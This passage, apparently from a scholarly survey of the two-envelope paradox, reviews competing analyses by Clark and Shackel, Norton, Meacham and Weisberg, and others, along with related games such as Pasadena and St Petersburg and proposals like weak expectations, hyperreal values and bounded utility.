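Clark and Shackel's reply then turns to causal structure. They ask why grouping by pair gives the right answer in the standard game, while grouping by your own amount gives it in a variant they had described in 2000. In that variant, the referee first draws A, choosing $1 with probability p_0 and 2^n dollars with probability p_(n−1) + p_n. If A is $1, B is $2. Otherwise the referee makes B half or double A, with odds of p_(n−1) to p_n. You receive A and may swap it for B. Clark and Shackel hold that you should always swap, for an average gain of 7/12, because here B depends on A and not the other way round.

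To test this, multiply out the probabilities. The chance that A is 2^n and B is half of it is

(p_(n−1) + p_n) × p_(n−1)/(p_(n−1) + p_n) = p_(n−1),

and by the same calculation the chance that B is double is p_n. These are exactly the probabilities in the standard game. For example, A is $4 with probability 9/32, and B is then $2 with probability 16/27, so the state ($4, $2) has probability 1/6. A is $2 with probability 1/4, and B is then $4 with probability 2/3, so ($2, $4) also has probability 1/6. Clark and Shackel allow that mirror-image states might not be equally probable in the variant, but they always are.

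A and B therefore have the same distribution in the two-stage game. Swapping doesn't change your chance of any result. For example, you have about a 21 per cent chance of ending up with at least $16 either way. If a swap were worth 7/12 of a dollar, you should be willing to pay 50 cents to exchange one lottery for another with the same chance of every prize. By the same reasoning, if the referee had filled the other envelope first and derived yours from it, you should be willing to pay 50 cents to avoid the exchange. So if indifference is right in the standard game because a swap leaves your prospects unchanged, it is right in the two-stage game for the same reason.

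The variant looks favourable because most two-stage games are. In Nalebuff's game with Ali and Baba, for example, the second envelope is worth 25 per cent more on average than the first, provided the first has a finite average. Clark and Shackel removed this advantage by choosing the odds in their variant to reproduce the standard game.

They defend the distinction by treating the infinite games as extensions of finite ones. If the first draw cannot exceed $8 but the second amount may still be double, the state ($8, $16) can occur but ($16, $8) cannot, and a swap gains about 66 cents on average. If you instead limit the standard game to a largest pair, the average gain is zero. Both results are correct, but without the limits the two games have the same states with the same probabilities, so the difference between the finite versions cannot show that you should choose differently in the infinite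 ones.

Clark and Shackel also compare the paradox with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put a large sum in a box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a smaller prize behind. Leaving the smaller prize is evidence that the box is full but does not cause it to be full. They grant that the analogy is inexact. It fails because, in either version of the envelope game, your decision to swap neither affects what is in the envelopes nor provides evidence about it, so evidential and causal reasoning cannot lead to different choices.

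### After you look

The two sides also disagree about what to do if you may open your envelope first. Meacham and Weisberg find this case easy. Once you see $4, only two outcomes are possible and the expected gain is positive, so you should swap. They see no conflict between swapping then and having no preference before you look, because only dominance of expectation would connect the two cases, and Chalmers has shown that this principle fails.

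Clark and Shackel reply that the choice depends on whether swapping is a good policy. They think you should ignore the amount you see unless it is $1. They imagine thousands of games in which you look, always swap and pay a premium of a quarter of the expected gain, or the whole $1 if you find $1. The other player could do the same, and you cannot both profit, so Clark and Shackel expect the policy to lose money, with a probability that rises with the number of games.

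The premium averages about 21 cents a game. But the average gain from swapping does not settle around zero, though the argument requires it to. Norton proved that in the games with k between 1/2 and 1, the average over many plays swings further and further from zero in both directions. In Clark and Shackel's game, the fluctuations in this average neither grow without limit nor die away. The chance that you are behind therefore stays only a little above one half, however many games you play.

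Their advice also does worse than Norton's strategy of swapping at every amount up to a limit. If you swap only when you find $1, you gain 1/12 of a dollar per game on average, or about 8 cents. If you swap whenever you find $8 or less, you gain 25/48 of a dollar, or about 52 cents, and you would keep 33 cents of it after paying the premium. With this second policy you can never win more than $8 or lose more than $4 in a game, so the long-run average settles. In the reply, Clark and Shackel infer that the expected gain at each amount above $1 must be zero because the overall average is zero. But by their own arithmetic, a player who finds $4 gains 4/9 of a dollar on average by swapping. Meacham and Weisberg, and Norton before them, are right that looking in the envelope can change what you should do.

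Gill doubts that expected values are a good guide even in finite games, and denies that the paradox has a single faulty step. Suppose the k = 2/3 game stops after 50 pairs of envelopes. A swap is then favourable at every amount except the largest, which you would hold about once in 2.5 billion games. If you swapped at every amount but that one, you would gain about $220,000 a game on average. Almost all of that gain comes from prizes so rare that you would be unlikely to come close to that average in a million games. The example is a reason not to rely on expected values for a limited number of plays. It doesn't count against Norton's diagnosis, because when there is a largest amount, the expected gain from always swapping exists and is zero.

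### What the average of conditional gains measures

If the expected gain is undefined, the figure of 7/12 still needs explaining, because it is a valid average of something. Ackermans identifies it as the gain you should now expect to calculate after looking in your envelope. That calculated gain will be positive whatever amount you find, so you can be sure in advance that you will want to swap once you have looked, but it does not follow that you should swap now. On this reading, Clark and Shackel were wrong to treat their three totals as rival ways of calculating the expected gain, since an undefined quantity cannot be calculated.

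To get from 7/12 to a decision, you need a further rule. Ackermans lists several that sound reasonable and that he thinks would lead you to swap.

One is the Preference Reflection Principle, a name he takes from Arntzenius and colleagues. The principle is that the value you attach to an option now should match the value you expect to attach to it later. A swap should therefore be worth 7/12 to you now if you are going to look in your own envelope, but −7/12 if you are going to look in the other one. The value of the same swap then depends on which envelope you will look in, which is a good reason to doubt the principle in this game.

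Alan Hájek's Avoid Certain Frustration Principle forbids an option if you are certain that your rational future self will wish you had chosen the other, unless this is true of both options. Ackermans applies it on the assumption that you will look in your original envelope. If you will instead look in whichever envelope you end up with, you will regret whichever choice you make, so the exception applies and the principle forbids neither option.

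The remaining rule, Expectation Dominance, is the principle that Norton and Chalmers reject, stated as a decision rule. Chalmers thought that it might hold under suitable restrictions, but Ackermans doubts that it is valid at all. Expectation Dominance is easy to confuse with ordinary dominance, which favours an option only if it pays more in every possible state. Swapping does not meet that condition because it loses money in half of all games.

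## From envelopes to other choices with unbounded payoffs

Dominance of expectation fails in many games besides the envelope game. Norton describes a whole class of them. Suppose you must choose between two options, a and b, whose payoffs are never negative and depend on which of infinitely many states is actual. The choice can produce an exchange paradox if it meets two conditions:

- Symmetry: every state has an equally probable counterpart in which a and b trade payoffs.
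- Non-uniqueness: the expected difference between b and a is a series that has no sum, or one whose sum depends on the order of its terms.

Symmetry ensures that neither option has a systematic advantage, but because of non-uniqueness, you can always split the states into cells so that b looks better in every cell.

To see how, we can list the probability-weighted gains from choosing b instead of a, and list the losses separately. By symmetry, the two lists contain the same sizes. The series does not converge absolutely, so the gains and the losses each add up to infinity. We take the first loss and join it to gains from the top of the other list until they outweigh it, which takes only finitely many gains because their total is infinite. The states used so far form the first cell. We then join the next loss to the next unused gains in the same way, and continue. The gains never run out,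 every state is eventually placed in a cell, and b has the higher expected payoff in every cell. If we instead join each gain to enough losses to outweigh it, a has the higher expected payoff in every cell.

In the k = 2/3 envelope game, the weighted gains are 1/6, 2/9, 8/27 and so on. It takes the first two gains to outweigh the first loss, 1/6, because the first gain only equals it. After that, a single gain outweighs each loss. The gain of 8/27 outweighs the loss of 2/9, the gain of 32/81 outweighs the loss of 8/27, and so on. The state with the loss of 2/9 is ($4, $2), and the state with the gain of 8/27 is ($4, $8), so the cell containing these two states consists of exactly the states in which you hold $4. The general recipe reproduces the argument for swapping, except that it puts the states in which you hold $1 and those in which you hold $2 in the same cell.

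The cells will usually be arbitrary collections of states that nobody would think to consider together. Norton remarks that the real challenge in inventing new paradoxes is finding a plausible story.

### The marble game

His own story takes place in a casino. An urn holds a white marble and a black one. The house draws at random, and whenever it draws black, it puts the marble back and adds another black one. Its score is the number of draws it needs to get the white marble. The probability of a score of n is 1/(n(n + 1)), which is 1/2 for a score of 1, 1/6 for 2 and 1/12 for 3. You get your score the same way. The player with the lower score pays the other twice the square of that score, and nobody pays if the scores are equal.

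The house draws first and keeps its score secret, and you decide whether to play. If the house scored 1, you cannot lose and have a 1/2 chance of winning $2, so your expected gain is $1. If it scored 2, you win $8 with probability 1/3 and lose $2 with probability 1/2, so your expected gain is 8/3 − 1 = 5/3. If it scored 3, you win $18 with probability 1/4, lose $2 with probability 1/2 and lose $8 with probability 1/6, so your expected gain is 9/2 − 1 − 4/3 = 13/6.

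Norton shows that the expected gain is positive for every house score. For a score of n it is

2(1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) + 2/(n + 1),

which grows slowly but without limit. It seems that you should play whatever the house has drawn. But you and the house draw by the same rules and face the same penalties, so the game cannot favour you.

If you weight each of these expected gains by the probability of the house's score, they add up to $2. If you group the outcomes by your own score instead, the total is −$2, and if you pair each outcome with its mirror image, it is 0. Norton doesn't calculate these totals, but his 1998 paper contained a game with three conflicting finite answers two years before Clark and Shackel published theirs. In Norton's game the individual terms also shrink to zero, so adding them in a suitable order can produce any total.

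In a footnote, Norton mentions a more extreme version where the penalty equals the winning score. Your expected gain is then infinite for every house score, much as in the St Petersburg envelopes that Chalmers described four years later. Norton kept this version out of the main text to avoid mixing the two paradoxes.

### What happens over many plays

An expected value normally predicts the average result of many plays. Under the strong law of large numbers, the average converges to the expected value with probability 1. Under the weak law, the average is very probably close to the expected value after enough plays. The weak law allows the average to occasionally be far from the expected value, even late in the sequence, provided that this is unlikely after any given large number of plays.

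In the envelope game, both laws fail. Norton proves that for any range around zero, however wide, the chance that the average gain from swapping lies outside it stays above 1/2 in the limit. This happens because a single result can dominate the total. With k = 2/3, a swap gains or loses at least $1,048,576 with probability (2/3)^20, or about once in 3,300 plays. In a million plays this happens about 300 times, and each such result alone would move the average by more than a dollar. By symmetry, the remaining results are at least as likely to reinforce the largest one as to offset it. Norton's bound of 1/2 is conservative, since the chance approaches 1.

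The average is better behaved in his variant with envelopes of $1, $1.50, $3, $4.125 and so on. Beyond the smallest pair, a swap gains (1/n)k^(−n) dollars with probability (1/2)(1 − k)k^n and loses the same amount with the same probability. The expected gain is still undefined, but large results are just rare enough for the weak law to hold. The test is whether a large amount times the chance of a result at least that large shrinks to zero as the amount grows. In the variant, this product is (1/n)k^(−n) × k^n = 1/n, which shrinks to zero, whereas in the original game it is 2^n × k^n, which grows.

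The average in the variant therefore settles near 0 in the weak sense but not the strong sense. In an endless run of plays, exceptional results keep moving the average far from 0, but this becomes so rare that the average is very unlikely to be far from 0 at any particular late stage.

### Infinite, missing and order-dependent sums

Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, discuss the Pasadena game, another game with an undefined expected value, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. You toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, you win 2^n/n dollars if n is odd and lose that amount if n is even. Multiplied by their probabilities and listed by number of tosses, the payoffs form the conditionally convergent series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., whose sum in that order is about 0.69.

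| Game | Sum of weighted payoffs | Average over many plays |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | Infinite | Grows without limit |
| Swapping, k = 2/3 | None in any order | Spreads out in both directions |
| Swapping, Norton's variant | Depends on the order | Settles near 0 (weak sense) |
| Pasadena | Depends on the order | Settles near 0.69 (weak sense) |

The St Petersburg game has no losses, so every order of summing gives infinity. In the other games, the gains and the losses each sum to infinity, so there is no agreed value.

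The Pasadena game is harder than the envelope game in one respect, because it lacks the symmetry on which Norton bases his case for indifference between the envelopes. His diagnosis explains why rival calculations disagree about the Pasadena game, but it doesn't settle whether to play.

*Putting Expectations in Order* (Baker 2007) argues that decision theory gives several conflicting verdicts on the Pasadena game, whereas Nover and Hájek complained that it gives none. Norton's account reconciles the two descriptions, since the series has no order-independent sum and each verdict comes from choosing an order. Having no verdict is also a problem, because the Altadena game pays a dollar more than Pasadena in every state and so is obviously better, but its expected value is also undefined. Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, discuss Terrence Fine's proof that the standard axioms allow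 any finite values for the two games, including a higher value for Pasadena than for Altadena.

### Attempts to extend expected value

Pruss (2013) points out that taking the limit of partial sums is only one way to sum an infinite series, and that using it in philosophy requires a justification. This need is greatest when the series is conditionally convergent. Proposals for valuing games with unbounded payoffs need a justification too.

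Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, offers a justification based on repeated play. If the average result settles near some number in the weak sense, that number is the game's weak expectation, and Easwaran suggests using it as the value of a single play. The Pasadena game is then worth about 69 cents. Vallentyne and Lauwers note that a weak expectation always equals the total you get by adding outcomes in increasing order of size. This order follows from how averages behave, so nobody has to stipulate it. If you repeatedly pay slightly more than the weak expectation to play, you will almost certainly end up behind.

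The weak expectation of swapping envelopes is 0 in Norton's variant. It does not exist in the k = 2/3 game, or in the marble game, where the product used in the test above approaches 2 instead of 0. The long run is also of doubtful relevance to someone who will swap only once. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

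*Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (Easwaran 2014) discusses principal values, which give values to more games. You ignore all gains and losses above some size and calculate the expected value of what remains. The principal value is the limit of that expected value as the cutoff rises. In the k = 2/3 game, the remaining gains and losses cancel, as they do with Norton's cutoff for improbable states, so the principal value of swapping is 0.

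A small change in the payoffs can eliminate that answer. Suppose someone adds one cent to the result of every swap. A cutoff at $1,024 then keeps the loss of $1,023.99 but drops the gain of $1,024.01, and the expected value of what remains is about −$2.95. With a cutoff at $1,025 it is about one cent, and at $1,048,576 it is about −$52.55. The expected value approaches no limit as the cutoff rises, so the sweetened swap has no principal value, although it is better than the ordinary one. Weak expectations avoid this problem because they exist only when such an unmatched loss becomes negligible. Principal values do not require this and so lose the link to long-run averages, which makes the symmetric cutoff an assumption about how to sum.

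Mark Colyvan's relative expectation, also from 2008, compares two options by taking the difference between their payoffs in each state, weighting it by the state's probability and adding up the results. Altadena beats Pasadena by exactly one dollar, and a St Petersburg game with every prize raised by a dollar beats the original by the same margin. Relative expectation avoids subtracting one infinity from another, but it works only if the weighted differences have a sum. In the envelope game, the differences are the gains and losses from swapping, and their weighted sum is the series that Norton showed has no value. Vallentyne and Lauwers combine Colyvan's proposal with Easwaran's by taking the weak expectation of the differences, but this still doesn't exist when k = 2/3.

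In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) assigns values to divergent sums using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal quantities. The value of an infinite sum is the hyperreal number represented by its sequence of partial sums. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. An ultrafilter defines which sets are large, and for every set of positions, either that set or its complement counts as large.

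The sum of Norton's series depends on the choice of ultrafilter, because every second partial sum is 0 and the others grow without limit. The sum is 0 if the even positions form a large set and infinite if the odd positions do. Ord treats a claim as determinate only if it holds for every ultrafilter, so on this approach it is indeterminate whether the series has a positive sum.

Ord's recipe for expected values, however, adds up outcomes by level of utility. Any given amount is as likely to be in one envelope as in the other, so both envelopes get the same infinite value, and swapping is worth exactly nothing. This verdict is right, but Ord acknowledges that it depends on adding up the outcomes in a particular order. The St Petersburg game is worth about log₂ ω, where ω is Ord's basic infinite number, if its outcomes are added up by utility level, but it is worth ω, which is infinitely larger,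 if they are added up by number of tosses. Ord also concedes that the recipe cannot cleanly show that doubling every payoff doubles a gamble's value.

Of these proposals, only weak expectations give an independent reason for adding the terms in one particular order, and they don't apply to the main envelope game. In *Flummoxing expectations*, Wilkinson argues more generally that extensions of expected utility theory often fail to rank options even when the right ranking seems obvious.

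### Restricting dominance or bounding utility

The envelope game assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, so utility has no upper limit. Anyone who does not reject such preferences has to restrict dominance of expectation when a partition has infinitely many cells.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) reject a ban on unbounded utility, which they call a "craven line of retreat". They imagine Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any chance, however small, of a longer life, if the extension were long enough. These preferences seem coherent, and only an unbounded utility scale can represent them.

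Their example of how dominance can fail is Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whichever other pieces she takes, she is better off also taking any given piece. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she takes them all and is expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality does not always require choosing the dominant option in infinite cases.

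Arntzenius and colleagues also adapt Broome's envelopes, using what amounts to Norton's distribution with k = 3/4. You learn the value of A and may pay a cent to receive B − A. Then someone erases your memory of the amount, tells you the value of B and offers you A − B for another cent. Each offer has a positive expected gain when you receive it, but if you accept both, you are certain to lose two cents. You have played the role of each of Norton's two players in turn. Arntzenius and colleagues say that you lack the ability to bind yourself in advance to refusing, and they do not call you irrational.

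Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, find this too lenient. They defend the Countable Sure Thing Principle, a version of dominance for infinite partitions that is stated without expected values. Under this principle, if option b is at least as good as option a conditional on each cell of the partition, then b is at least as good overall. If b is also better conditional on some cell, then b is better overall.

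Their main example is Lin, who values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers her another such ticket plus $100 in exchange for hers, so she spends $50 on the round trip to meet him. On his porch, she learns that his ticket has won $16. She now prefers her own unresolved ticket, as she would have done whatever his had won, so she goes home without trading, certain to be $50 worse off than if she had never left.

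Russell and Isaacs argue that the apple case does not excuse Lin. Eve can improve on every possible selection of pieces, so she cannot avoid choosing something worse than an available alternative, whereas Lin could have. The appeal to binding has nothing to do with infinity, and if it excuses Lin, it also undermines the case for the ordinary, finite sure-thing principle.

The envelopes raise another problem. Suppose that in the k = 2/3 game you receive ten cents if you keep your envelope. While it is sealed, you should keep it, because keeping gives you the same chance of each amount as swapping, plus a dime. But if you look, you will give up the dime and swap, since swapping gains you at least 20 cents on average whatever amount you see. You should therefore pay five cents now to avoid looking. Advice raises the same problem. A friend who had seen inside your envelope would always tell you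 to swap, and one who had seen inside the other would always tell you to keep yours, although both know more than you do. But if you could commit to swapping only at amounts up to $512, looking would be worth about $2.12 a play.

Bounding utility removes these problems. The average utility of each envelope is then finite, so by the earlier argument for finite averages, swapping cannot be favourable at every amount. Russell and Isaacs show that the Countable Sure Thing Principle requires a slightly weaker condition, that no endless sequence of prospects has each at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. This rules out valuing $1, $2, $4 and so on linearly, but it allows some goods to be infinitely better than others. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that these preferences can be represented by sequences of bounded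 numbers, ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first entry where they differ.

The drawback of bounding utility is that it changes how you value finite outcomes. Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee's objection that, if utility is bounded, there must be some future date such that you should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. They find the objection even more troubling when other people's lives are at stake, and say they are not sure what to think. Ord adds that bounded utility prevents an extra happy life from having the same value regardless of how many others there are. Ord would rather give up the sure-thing principle for infinite gambles, but accepts that this has a drawback too.

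Bounding each person's utility doesn't protect a group either. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a series of bets, due to McGee, on when a coin first lands tails. The first bet wins $3 if that happens on the first toss. The second loses $4 if it happens on the first toss but wins $9 if it happens on the second. The third loses $10 if it happens on the second toss but wins $21 if it happens on the third, and so on. Each bet has a positive expected value, and these values add up to $2. But whenever tails first comes, one bet wins $1 less than the next bet loses, so anyone who takes them all loses exactly $1.

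We can also divide the bets among infinitely many people, so that each is half as likely to win more than $2 as to lose $1. Each person has a good bet even if their utility is bounded, but the group is certain to lose a dollar. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) study a related conflict between two principles for infinite populations: that what is better for everyone is better overall, and that what is sure to turn out better is better on balance. They find that the conflict also affects many decision theories that do not rely on expected value.
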